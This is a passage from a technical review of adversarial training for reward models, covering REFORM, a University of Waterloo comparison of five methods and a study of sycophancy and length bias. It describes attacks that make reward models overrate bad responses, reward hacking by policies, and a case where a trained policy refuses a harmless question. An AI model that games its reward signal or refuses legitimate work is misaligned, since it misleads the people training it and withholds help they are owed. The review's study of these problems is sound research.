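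Adv-RM may also miss plausible mistakes in reasoning. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) adapted it to reward models that score each step of a maths solution, as a baseline for their own method. When the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the solutions, Adv-RM led to 76.1% correct answers on average across five benchmarks, about the same as a majority vote among five answers with no reward model. Another baseline, trained on wrong steps that are difficult to spot (hard negatives), reached 80.0%. With Gemma-3-27B, Adv-RM reached 59.9% and the hard-negative baseline 76.2%. Adv-RM was not designed for this task, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own, but the result is what one would expect if two reward models often accept the same convincing wrong step. Juneja and colleagues' own method labels each altered step by comparing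 it with a reference solution, so the label doesn't depend on a second reward model.

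## REFORM: the reward model guides the search for its own errors

Adv-RM looks only for responses that a reward model overrates, but a reward model can also give a good response a low score. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that searches for both kinds of error. Pathmanathan and Huang developed it at the University of Maryland and published it in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. Unlike Adv-RM, REFORM needs neither reinforcement learning nor a second reward model, because the reward model's own scores guide the search.

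One of REFORM's examples shows how serious it can be when a reward model underrates a response. A user asks how to launch a cyberattack on a bank and profit from the panic. Both responses in the preference data comply, and the reward model scored them 3.28 and 2.08. It gave −1.21 to a refusal with odd capital letters and spelling mistakes.

A single underrated response is usually less dangerous than a single overrated one. When a reward model picks the best of 16 responses, one overrated response can spoil the choice, but one underrated response does no harm as long as the sample contains another good one. Underrating matters more when it affects a whole class of answers. If the reward model underrates refusals of dangerous requests, for example, training pushes the policy away from refusing, and the responses it writes instead may look normal.

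### Steering the policy one token at a time

A language model writes a response in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. To get an underrated good response, Pathmanathan and Huang start with a policy trained on the human preferences, which should mostly write acceptable answers. At each step they take the policy's five most likely next tokens, add each one to the text so far, and score the five unfinished responses with the reward model. They then choose the token $v$ that minimises

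$$r(x,\,y_{<i}v)\;-\;\alpha\,\log \pi(v \mid x,\,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $\pi$ gives the policy's probability for the token, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the fluency term. Since $-\log\pi$ is large for unlikely tokens, this term keeps the search from lowering the score with nonsense.

The 2025 paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would do the reverse. The workshop version has the minus sign, and the code in the appendix also favors likely tokens. Suppose a policy is answering a request for bomb-making instructions and has written "It's". With made-up numbers and $\alpha = 0.5$, the two signs give these results:

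| Next token | Probability | Reward score | With minus sign | With plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| DANGEROUS | 0.05 | −1.5 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| a stray word fragment | 0.001 | −1.8 | 1.65 | −5.25 |

The search picks the candidate with the lowest number. With the minus sign, that is "DANGEROUS", which lowers the score and keeps the meaning, while with the plus sign it would be the stray fragment. The code doesn't follow the formula exactly, though. It converts the five reward scores into probabilities, adds the policy's probabilities with equal weight, and draws a token at random from the result.

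To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, Pathmanathan and Huang swap the chosen and rejected labels in the preference data and train another policy on the flipped pairs, so that it tends to write the kind of response people rejected. They then steer this policy toward high reward by maximising $r + \alpha\log\pi$.

One weakness of the search is that it uses the reward model to score unfinished responses, although the model was trained on complete ones. Ideally, the search would use the average score over all the ways a response could continue, but that would take far too long to compute. Pathmanathan and Huang rely on earlier work that found scoring the unfinished text works well enough in practice. They also found that considering ten or more tokens at each step uncovered more overrated bad responses but made the text less readable, so they stayed with five and accepted that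 they would miss some errors.

### Selecting the pairs and retraining

The training data are 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset (HH) and 75,077 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University. In each, Pathmanathan and Huang search only around the 5% of pairs with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss (about 2,100 and 3,750 pairs), which the reward model already ranks correctly by the widest margins. They chose these pairs because low-loss pairs strongly influenced what the model learned in an earlier study, by Pathmanathan and others, of tampering with preference data. That influence is a little surprising, because such pairs barely affect the loss by the end of training. The choice may also help because a new response has to cross a wide margin to reverse the ranking, so the errors that the search finds tend to be large.

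A filter then keeps only the responses that the reward model misranks. A supposedly good response $y'_+$ stays only if it scores below the original rejected response, $r(x,y'_+) < r(x,y_-)$, and a supposedly bad response $y'_-$ stays only if it scores above the original chosen one, $r(x,y'_-) > r(x,y_+)$. Each remaining response becomes half of a new preference pair, with the correct response marked as chosen. One original pair can produce two new ones, so the additions can reach 10% of the data, which is still far less than RRM adds, although Pathmanathan and Huang usually give the figure as 5%.

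REFORM trains a new reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs together. Further training the existing model on only the new pairs takes less compute, but it cut accuracy on BeaverTails from 68.75% to 51.51%, roughly chance. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised accuracy only to 52.32%. The filter may explain the drop. It keeps only pairs that the existing model ranks the wrong way round, so one easy way for the model to fit them all is to reverse its ordinary judgments. Including the original pairs in training rules out that shortcut.

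### Did the good responses stay good?

REFORM labels the responses in its new pairs according to which policy generated them, without human labelers. A response counts as good if it came from the policy trained on the real preferences, regardless of how steering changed it.

Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rated samples of the responses for harm, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). The first version of the paper, *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (2025), used only Gemini. The check measured how close each new response's rating was to that of the original response. By this measure, the responses mostly kept their class.

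The check is narrow because a harmless response can still be useless. It also gives the wrong result when the original response is bad. In the cyberattack example, the chosen response helps the attacker, so the refusal would be penalized for being much less harmful.

Some of the published examples that REFORM counts as good responses are hard to call good. One user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The chosen response suggests glitter or confetti, and the rejected one suggests dirt or cat litter. The search produced a rambling, misspelled refusal that scored −3.56, and REFORM counts it as a good response that the reward model underrated, though many people would prefer the rejected response. When Pathmanathan and Huang attacked a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 14B, a Chinese language model, the search sometimes switched to Chinese in answer to English questions. One such refusal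 ended up repeating the Chinese word for "ring". The reward model scored it far below instructions for loan fraud, which is arguably a mistake, but the refusal isn't a good answer either.

The overrated bad responses can be more convincing. For a prompt about how to make a partner feel inferior, the Qwen-based reward model gave 0.50 to advice against doing so and 4.16 to a misspelled response that recommended mockery and even physical abuse.

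Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM's search with two simpler methods. One has a language model change the response at random, and the other has it change a named attribute, such as clarity or relevance. Both did about as well as REFORM at finding overrated bad responses, but badly at finding underrated good ones. The attribute method was at a disadvantage on the good responses, because its prompts were written to make them worse while the test rewarded keeping them good. To save money, they also gave each method only one attempt per example. REFORM therefore did better only at finding underrated good responses, which a policy can't exploit for extra reward. Random changes seem to work about as well for finding the errors behind reward hacking.

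### Padding, capitals, repetition and misspelling

To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had Llama-3-70B-Instruct alter the chosen responses in the test data in four ways. It padded the responses with extra words, or it put harmful words in capitals, repeated them, or misspelled them. They then measured the relative drop in a reward model's accuracy, $100\,(A-A')/A$, where $A$ is its accuracy on the original pairs and $A'$ its accuracy after the change. A fall from 70% to 35% is a relative drop of 50%.

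The average drop was smaller after REFORM for reward models built on both Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and smaller than with RRM. The 2026 abstract reports an average improvement of 35% to 45%. The exception was capitalization, where the retrained model did slightly worse than the ordinary one. This is odd, because the errors the search found included responses with strange capitals.

This is some evidence that the robustness transfers, since a different program made the test responses. But Pathmanathan and Huang describe their own search results as examples of capitals, misspelling and verbosity, so most of the tests closely resemble the training examples.

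A more basic problem is that the test altered only the chosen response, so a reward model can pass by giving high scores to damaged text in general. The published examples suggest this may have happened. The retrained model's scores appear under the heading "Rejected Reward", which is almost certainly a labeling mistake.

| Change to the chosen response | Ordinary model, before | Ordinary model, after | REFORM, before | REFORM, after |
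|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 4.63 | −15.44 | 3.81 | 4.53 |
| Capitals | 1.71 | −0.34 | 2.09 | 1.47 |
| Repetition | 3.28 | −8.38 | 3.39 | 8.75 |

The ordinary model clearly overreacts. But repeating words like "malware" in a response that assists a cyberattack raised the REFORM model's score by more than five points, from 3.39. A reward model that ignored repetition would have left the score almost unchanged, and one that agreed with people would probably have lowered it. The test counts the increase as a success because the altered response still scores higher than the rejected one.

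The padded example is doubtful for a different reason. Llama rewrote the question along with the answer, and the printed result is one very long sentence that begins as a question and stops halfway through. A low score would be reasonable, though not one as low as −15.44, yet the retrained model preferred this text to the clear original answer.

Three examples can't establish a general pattern, but the training data may explain them. Every underrated good response in the new pairs is somewhat damaged text marked as chosen. The overrated bad responses should balance this, since they are often damaged too and are marked as rejected, but the search missed more of them. REFORM's pairs may therefore teach a reward model that strange text is often fine, whereas Adv-RM's teach it that strange text is bad. Making the same four changes to the rejected responses would show whether padding or repetition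 now helps a bad answer outscore a good one.

### Accuracy on 512 pairs

Pathmanathan and Huang also measured accuracy on 512 unaltered pairs from the test split of each dataset. Because people labelled these pairs, the results are more direct evidence of agreement with human preferences than Adv-RM's RewardBench results. The figures are for the Mistral reward models.

| Test set | Ordinary training | REFORM | Change | Pairs lost |
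|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 63.28% | 62.69% | −0.59 | 3 |
| BeaverTails | 68.75% | 67.01% | −1.74 | about 9 |

Both changes are small losses, and Pathmanathan and Huang describe the accuracy as preserved. Whether the data support that depends on the sampling error. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6328 \times 0.3672}{512}} \approx 0.021,$$

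or 2.1 percentage points on HH. On BeaverTails it is 2.0 points. A 95% range runs about two standard errors either way, so the ordinary model's true accuracy on HH could be anywhere from about 59% to 67%.

The error on the difference is somewhat smaller than these figures imply, because both reward models scored the same pairs and only the pairs they rank differently affect the comparison. If those pairs make up a share $d$ of the total, the standard error of the change is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$. A guess of $d = 15\%$ seems reasonable for two models trained separately on slightly different data, and it gives a standard error of 1.7 points. The 95% range is then −3.9 to +2.8 points on HH and −5.1 to +1.6 on BeaverTails. Averaging the two datasets gives a loss of 1.2 points, with a range from −3.5 to +1.2.

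These results rule out a collapse like the one from training on the new pairs alone. They also make a gain of more than about three points unlikely on either dataset. They don't rule out a gain of one point or a loss of three or four, which would matter to a developer. The calculation leaves out chance differences between training runs, which could add a point or so in either direction.

Disagreement among annotators makes the HH result even harder to interpret. If the disagreement is random and roughly halves any real change, the measured loss of 0.6 points corresponds to a real loss of about 1.2 points, and the range also doubles.

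A larger test would have been easy to run, because scoring a pair takes a fraction of a second and the 512 pairs were sampled from larger test sets. With the same 15% disagreement, about 6,000 pairs would reduce the standard error of the change to half a percentage point.

### Policies that learned to refuse

Pathmanathan and Huang then used the reward models to select the best of 16 responses, to train a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), and to choose training pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. For DPO, an ordinary model generated two responses to each prompt and the reward model ranked them.

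Gemini rated the results for harm on the same 1-to-5 scale. On BeaverTails, the policies and selected responses based on REFORM's reward model were slightly less harmful in all three settings. DPO on HH gave a similar result, as did best-of-16 and DPO with the Qwen-based reward model. Readability, measured by how predictable the responses were to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, stayed about the same. Variety changed little, falling slightly on both measures under DPO with the Mistral reward models.

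Pathmanathan and Huang call the harm rating "utility", but it doesn't measure usefulness, so a policy that refused every request would get a perfect score. REFORM adds many refusals to the data as good responses that were underrated. Its reward model could easily have learned to score refusals higher, and the test would count this as an improvement. One of the published PPO responses is consistent with this. When a user asks how to draft a national policy for culling an overpopulated bird species, the model replies that it doesn't know whether it may answer directly, then says nothing of substance. A test of over-refusal on harmless questions, or a few hundred human comparisons, would have shown whether the model had improved or just refused more often.

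Pathmanathan and Huang address the worry that a reward model more tolerant of damaged text would lead policies to write it. They answer that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, and that best-of-n can only choose among responses the starting model writes. This is a fair explanation of why the readability scores held up, but it is less reassuring about long training runs, because they stopped PPO early.

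### Were spurious features removed?

Pathmanathan and Huang write in the abstract that REFORM improves alignment "by removing spurious correlations". Their evidence comes from the responses that the reward models rejected when choosing pairs for DPO. The ordinary model gave some of them extremely low scores, and the retrained model did so less often. The researchers read these responses and concluded that many had scored low for spurious reasons.

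The paper prints four example responses with scores from both the ordinary and the retrained reward model. The ordinary model gave −19.6 to a factual answer about what crack cocaine is, and the retrained model gave it 6.1. The score for sensible advice to an environmental regulator about companies offering favors rose from −11.2 to 9.0. The score for a refusal to help someone manipulate public records rose from −11.8 to 5.7, and the score for a plan to rob a gas station rose from −13.4 to −4.8.

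The crack cocaine answer is the most persuasive example, since a model that scores a plain factual answer that low is probably reacting to the topic or to certain words. But all four scores rose, including the one for the robbery plan, and a general rise alone isn't evidence of improvement because only differences between scores for the same prompt matter. The four examples don't include the alternatives that the ordinary model preferred, so they don't show whether the sensible answers now score higher than those alternatives.

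Pathmanathan and Huang also never say which spurious feature the model stopped using, which a test like RM-Bench could have shown. Their padding and repetition tests come closest to identifying one, but in the published examples the retrained model scored the longer and more repetitive versions higher. REFORM seems to have corrected some absurdly low scores, which is a narrower result than removing spurious correlations.

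The REFORM paper's discussion of its limits is more careful than its abstract. The researchers say the method finds errors without explaining them, can't generate every possible error, and doesn't make a reward model universally robust, for instance to paraphrases in different styles. They suspect that guarantees would require working on the model's internal representations of text, where one point can stand for many wordings. They also suggest a more immediate improvement, which is to have people label the responses the search finds before training on them.

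## The Waterloo comparison of five adversarial training methods

Adv-RM's accuracy test used no human votes, and REFORM's used only 512 pairs from each dataset. Tamber and colleagues at the University of Waterloo ran a much larger test. They measured one family of reward models on resistance to attacks, accuracy on thousands of human votes, and the quality of the policies trained with them. They released the paper in February 2026 and presented it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

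Tamber and colleagues built the reward models on two small chat models from Meta, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained them on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and about 80,000 pairs from an older Skywork collection. HelpSteer3 records how strongly each annotator preferred the chosen response, and a strong preference counted three times as much in the loss as a slight one. Most of the attack results are for the 3B model. They ran the same experiments on the retrievers that search engines use to find passages that may answer a query, and on the rerankers that put those passages in order.

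### The five methods

All five methods alter the training inputs and penalise the reward model if it reacts to the change in the wrong way.

The crudest method makes simple edits, such as dropping a letter, swapping two letters or repeating a word.

HotFlip, a technique from 2018, looks for the token swaps that raise the score most. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} r$ shows how the score responds to small changes in the embedding $e_i$ of the $i$-th token, so the effect of replacing that token with another token $v$ is roughly

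$$\Delta r \approx (e_v - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i} r .$$

A program can estimate this for the whole vocabulary at once, without scoring thousands of edited texts. The swaps it picks usually turn the text into gibberish.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) shifts the embeddings, so the altered input need not match any real text. The program starts from a small random shift, takes one step in the direction that most increases the Bradley-Terry loss, and keeps the result within a radius $\epsilon$ of the original. The reward model then trains on the ordinary loss plus the loss on the shifted input. Pathmanathan and Huang thought real guarantees would need this kind of approach.

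Sentence insertion adds an unrelated sentence to a response, such as an advert for a health product. For paraphrasing, Google's Gemma-3-27B rewords each response, and training adds a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the reward model's scores for the original and reworded versions.

Simple edits, HotFlip and insertion use a squared hinge penalty instead, which applies only if the altered response $y'$ scores higher than the original $y$:

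$$w\,\big[\max\big(0,\; r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)\big]^2 .$$

Suppose a response scores 1.0, and the same response with some scrambled words scores 1.6. The increase is 0.6, and its square is 0.36. With $w = 0.5$, the medium setting for simple edits, the penalty is 0.18, about as large as the 3B model's average loss on an ordinary pair. With $w = 32$, the high setting, the penalty is 11.5, far larger than the rest of the loss. If the scrambled version scores lower than the original, whether 0.9 or −5, the penalty is zero at any setting.

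The penalty avoids the labelling problem in Adv-RM and REFORM because it compares a response only with a damaged copy of itself, so nobody has to decide which of two different answers is better. This relies on the relatively safe assumption that typos, gibberish and stray adverts don't improve a response.

The penalty applies only to score increases, so a reward model can give −5 to an excellent answer with one typo without being penalized. The attack tests in this study wouldn't detect this, because they also count only increases. REFORM's tests counted only decreases, so a reward model that scored all damaged text very low would do well in the Waterloo tests and badly in REFORM's.

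Tamber and colleagues also combined every method except paraphrasing. The combined version uses PGD on every token and, to save compute, picks one of the other three methods at random for each response. Training a 3B reward model this way took about nine hours on four H100 chips. That is much less compute than the 448 extra A100 hours for two rounds of Adv-RM, even allowing for Adv-RM's larger 8B model.

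The Waterloo researchers trained each single method at three strengths, set by $w$ or $\epsilon$. Medium was the strength with the lowest loss on a development set, which is a set of pairs kept out of training and used to choose settings. The low and high strengths had to give a higher loss than medium but a lower loss than the model without adversarial training.

### Which attacks still worked

Tamber and colleagues started the attacks from 100 RewardBench 2 prompts whose responses every reward model in the comparison had ranked correctly. A program then edited each prompt's three bad responses until they outscored the good one or 512 steps had passed, for a total of 300 attempts per attack. For insertion, the program instead added an unrelated sentence to the good response, and the attack succeeded if the score went up. Scoring a padded good answer higher is a much milder error than ranking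 a bad answer first, so the insertion figures aren't comparable with the others.

One attack used a masked language model (MLM), which is trained to fill in missing words, to suggest replacements that fit the context. None of the training methods used MLM swaps, so this was the only real test of whether the combined version's robustness carried over to an attack it had not been trained on. The table gives attack success rates for the 3B model at medium strength, with the average number of steps in brackets.

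| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | MLM swaps | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Insertion | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrasing | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
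| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Combined training cut the success of simple edits and HotFlip by about 30 points each and nearly eliminated insertion errors. Against MLM swaps, it prevented only seven of the 298 attacks that had worked on the ordinary model. The attack search needed more steps, 83 on average instead of 49, so some protection transferred, but the extra steps would hardly hinder a patient attacker.

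Training on either simple edits or HotFlip protected against the other, particularly at high strength, where training on simple edits lowered HotFlip's success rate to 70.0% and HotFlip training lowered that of simple edits to 30.3%. High-strength HotFlip training also had the largest effect on MLM swaps, lowering their success rate to 89.7%. It protected better than the medium-strength combination against every attack except insertion. So the paper's finding that combining methods usually gives the most robustness depends on comparing them at medium strength. Tamber and colleagues give no attack success rates for the high-strength combination, although they later trained policies against it.

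Insertion training protected against edits more than PGD did, which is surprising because adding an advert is very different from scrambling letters. Across all strengths, the correlation between the strength of insertion training and resistance to simple edits was 0.64, compared with 0.40 for PGD. Training on edits did little against insertion, and PGD at its low and high settings raised the rate of insertion errors to about 4%. These patterns may not carry over to other models. In rerankers, stronger insertion training correlated with slightly less resistance to simple edits (−0.20).

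Paraphrase training had almost no effect, although Wu and colleagues got better results from it in their 2025 *reWordBench* study. The comparison is a little unfair to paraphrase training because none of the four attacks is a paraphrase, whereas the methods that train on simple edits, HotFlip and insertion were each tested on the kind of change they train for.

### When an attack improves the response

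The 97% success rate for MLM swaps probably overstates how often the reward model was wrong, because the swaps can make a bad response less harmful. In one published example, a user asks how to build a program that generates racial slurs. The good response refuses, and the bad one gives a step-by-step guide. The attacks could change only the last few steps. HotFlip took 371 swaps to make the guide outscore the refusal, and left the end of it unreadable. The MLM attack took 195 and left the end clumsy but mostly readable. The edited text warns that sharing the material is dangerous and that generating racist content is illegal.

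Most people would still prefer the refusal, so this attack did expose an error. But a search that can replace hundreds of words with plausible alternatives is partly rewriting the answer, and will sometimes improve it. Tamber and colleagues make a similar point about single MLM swaps, where a small rise in score may not be a mistake. They did not have people read the successful attacks, so the share that exposed real errors is unknown. This matters most for the MLM attack, because it is the one that tests transfer.

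### Small searches flatter a defence

The attacks use beam search, which keeps the best few edited versions at each step and tries several more edits on each. Tamber and colleagues used simple edits to attack two retrievers, one without adversarial training and one with high-strength training on such edits. They ran a smaller search and a larger one.

| Search | Ordinary retriever | Adversarially trained retriever |
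|---|---|---|
| 8 versions, 8 edits each, up to 128 steps | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 16 versions, 16 edits each, up to 512 steps | 99.66% | 78.01% |

Adversarial training seems to have stopped 87% of the attacks that would otherwise work with the smaller search, and 22% with the larger one. The larger search tries up to about 131,000 edited texts for each passage, 16 times as many as the smaller one. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained to classify text. They found that an attack's success rose smoothly as they put more computing into it, against both adversarially trained and undefended models.

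A low attack success rate therefore means little unless we know how large the search was. Adv-RM's training ended after two rounds because the attacker no longer succeeded, but a longer search might have found more successful attacks. The number of steps an attack needs is more informative, and combined training nearly tripled that number for simple edits and HotFlip.

It is harder to say how large a search matters for RLHF. Judging from the training settings, each run of the Waterloo policy training scored roughly 330,000 responses, but only four per prompt at a time, which is a very shallow search of any one prompt. But a trick that a policy learns on one prompt can work on thousands of others, while the beam search starts afresh on each prompt.

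### Accuracy on human votes

Tamber and colleagues tested the reward models on the human votes in PPE and on RewardBench 2. They didn't use either benchmark to choose the training settings, so the PPE votes count as held-out human judgments.

| Reward model | PPE votes | RewardBench 2 | Development loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary | 61.3% | 65.3% | 0.184 |
| 3B, combined, medium | 60.7% | 65.1% | 0.177 |
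| 3B, combined, high | 61.4% | 64.4% | 0.182 |
| 8B, ordinary | 63.4% | 70.3% | 0.157 |
| 8B, combined, medium | 64.2% | 71.4% | 0.154 |
| 8B, combined, high | 63.9% | 70.3% | 0.158 |

The changes in PPE accuracy are −0.6 and +0.1 points for the 3B model and +0.8 and +0.5 for the 8B one. To judge them, one needs the number of votes behind each figure. Not all of PPE's 16,038 votes count, because Frick and colleagues leave out ties. In the Chatbot Arena sample in *DIAL* (2026), a paper on LLM judges, 5,430 of 7,738 votes expressed a clear preference. In an older Arena dataset, 29.4% of votes were ties, according to *TODO* (2024), which proposes a way to train on ties. If about 70% of the PPE votes are also decisive, some 11,300 remain, and the standard error of the 3B model's accuracy is

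$$\sqrt{\frac{0.613 \times 0.387}{11{,}300}} \approx 0.0046,$$

or about 0.46 percentage points.

If two models rank 15% of pairs differently, the same guess as for REFORM, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is $\sqrt{0.15/11{,}300}$, or 0.36 points. The spread of accuracies in the study provides a rough check on that guess. Tamber and colleagues trained 17 adversarial versions of the 3B model across all methods and strengths, and the PPE accuracies of these versions have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Two such models would typically differ by about 0.4 points by chance.

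With a standard error of 0.4, a change needs to be about 0.8 points to stand out from chance. Only the medium-strength 8B model, the best of four, reaches that. Its gain could be real, and disagreement among voters may hide part of it, but it could also be luck. The 3B results don't support a real gain, since the 17 adversarial 3B models average 61.1% on PPE, compared with 61.3% for the ordinary model, and only four beat it.

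The data rule out a serious loss, since a drop of more than about 1.5 points on PPE is implausible for any of the four combined models. This limit is much tighter than REFORM's 512 pairs could give.

RewardBench 2 is less precise. Malik and colleagues weight its six domains equally, although the smallest has 102 prompts and the largest has 495. The standard error of the overall score is about 1.2 points for a model of this quality, and the changes of −0.2, −0.9, +1.1 and 0.0 points are all smaller than that. High-strength insertion training produced the largest gain of any single method, 2.0 points, but that model's PPE accuracy was 0.1 points lower than the ordinary model's.

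All 17 adversarially trained 3B models had a lower development loss than the ordinary model, which Tamber and colleagues treat as a sign that robustness and ordinary performance often improve together. This is weak evidence, because they chose the settings for the individual methods partly by requiring that lower loss. They say the trend in benchmark accuracy is less clear for reward models. It is clearer for search, where combined training raised the average benchmark score from 57.0 to 57.7 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers.

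The study does not test length, formatting or other aspects of style. The closest test is insertion, which makes a response longer but no better by adding an irrelevant sentence. The ordinary 3B model rewarded such sentences only 2.33% of the time, so any bias it had toward length must have been toward longer answers that stayed on topic. None of the five methods would discourage that bias.

### Policies trained against the reward models

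In the last experiment, Tamber and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama policies against the ordinary reward model and the two combined ones. Each policy was built on the same Llama model as its reward model. They rescaled the rewards so that all three reward models' scores had the same average and spread on the starting policy's responses. They ran every setup at two KL penalties, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.02$.

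Policies trained against the combined reward models moved less from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token, and those trained against the high-strength reward model moved least. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, compared responses to 1,774 prompts from two public test sets. It judged each pair in both orders and gave a score from −2 to 2. The table shows the average scores of the 8B policies against the original Llama.

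| Reward model used in training | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| Combined, medium | +0.34 | +0.32 |
| Combined, high | +0.34 | +0.32 |

In direct comparisons, the policies from the combined reward models beat those from the ordinary one in all four cases, by 0.07 points at the lower KL penalty and 0.10 at the higher one. The closest result was 46.3% wins to 42.6% losses, and the clearest was 45.8% to 38.9%. Excluding ties, these policies won between 52% and 54% of the time. The differences are statistically significant but small, and medium and high strength did not differ significantly.

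The significance tests account for the choice of prompts but not for chance differences between training runs. Each setting seems to have been run once, so the four comparisons involve six policies. An LLM judged the responses, with no human raters. This is less of a concern here than in Adv-RM's attack tests, because these are ordinary policy responses, but the LLM may still favor certain styles. Tamber and colleagues don't report response lengths. If the combined reward models led to longer or more neatly formatted answers, that alone might explain a win rate of 53%.

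The results also don't show reward hacking in the strict sense. At the end of training, the policy trained against the ordinary reward model was still clearly better than the original Llama, and there are no earlier judge scores to show whether it had once been even better. Tamber and colleagues infer less hacking from the smaller KL divergence and better judge scores taken together.

### Why a reward model with a higher loss trained a better policy

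The high-strength 8B reward model had a slightly higher development loss than the ordinary one, 0.158 against 0.157, yet the judge preferred its policies. The tiny size of the difference partly explains this. The high-strength model also predicted PPE votes slightly better, so it was hardly worse on ordinary pairs. The medium-strength model had a lower loss and higher accuracy than the high-strength one, but its policies were no better, which suggests that small differences on static tests don't matter much here.

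Adversarial training seems to have steered the policies in a better direction, not just made them more cautious as a larger KL penalty would. With the ordinary reward model, doubling the KL penalty lowered the judge's score for the policy from 0.29 to 0.21. The policies trained with the combined reward models stayed closer to the starting model and still scored higher.

Tamber and colleagues suggest that robustness brings benefits that static benchmarks miss. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a more exact account of how that could happen. They prove, in a simplified setting, that some reward errors harm a policy, some make no difference and some help. In the simplest case, where responses have no features in common, training changes the logit of response $y$ (the number that determines its probability) at the rate

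$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $V$ is the policy's current average reward. A response that scores below the average loses probability whether its score is slightly too low or far too low. Underrating poor responses is therefore mostly harmless. Underrating mediocre ones can even speed up learning, because a policy may otherwise spend a long time on responses that are likely and only fairly good. Accuracy treats all these errors as equally bad.

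This fits the hinge penalty fairly well. The penalty can only lower the scores of altered text, so the new errors from high-strength training are probably responses scored too low. Such errors could raise the loss on ordinary pairs without harming the policy, unless the underrated responses are among the best.

The same formula multiplies the effect of a response by its probability, so Shang and colleagues find that errors on very unlikely responses have almost no influence, at least over a limited amount of training. A Llama policy will almost never write text with a hundred scrambled words, so correcting the scores of such text can't directly explain why the policies improved.

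A more plausible explanation is that seeing many damaged copies of each response made the reward model's score depend less on incidental wording, including in text that policies do write. That would improve the reward signal but barely show in accuracy. This explanation is a guess, which could be tested by collecting ordinary policy responses on which the two reward models disagree and asking people which model is right. The theory is also limited, since the proofs cover only a single prompt and a much simpler kind of model than a neural network. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, their improved accuracy measures, which account for how harmful each error is, usually predicted policy quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

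### Larger reward models were not harder to fool

Tamber and colleagues also attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, which has had no adversarial training of this kind as far as they know.

| Size | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | MLM swaps | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3B | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8B | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The 8B version is far more accurate than the 3B one (84.1% against 74.7% on RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' results), but it was easier to fool with every attack. Howe and colleagues similarly found that larger text classifiers were not consistently more robust unless they had explicit safety training. With only three models, the 3B version's advantage could be an accident of one training run. Still, a developer can't assume that a more accurate reward model is also more robust.

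Skywork's 3B model started from the same 3B Llama as the Waterloo reward models but was trained on 26 million ordinary preference pairs. It resisted edits about as well as the medium-strength combination did. It was slightly better against simple edits, slightly worse against HotFlip, and better against MLM swaps, where combined training barely helped. It also scores nearly ten points higher on RewardBench 2. More accurate models may be harder to fool because they start with a wider gap between good and bad responses, but then the 8B version should have been the hardest to fool, and it wasn't. Tamber and colleagues couldn't test whether adversarial training would add anything on top of the 26 million pairs because Skywork didn't release them.

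## Training against length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery, checked against human votes

None of the five methods in the Waterloo comparison would stop a reward model from favoring long or neatly formatted answers that stay on topic. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and New York University tried to correct such preferences directly. They chose five features that a reward model might overvalue: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). People voted on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The researchers then trained reward models against each feature and used the votes to check whether the models agreed better with people.

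### Pairs that differ in one feature

To separate each feature from quality, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to add more of that feature, and then rewrite it again to take the feature out. The test compares the two rewrites, a biased version and a plain version. Comparing a rewrite with the original answer would be unfair, since rewriting can also fix clumsy sentences or drop details.

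Each feature had 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon were short questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about language-processing research, where vagueness is clearly a flaw in an answer.

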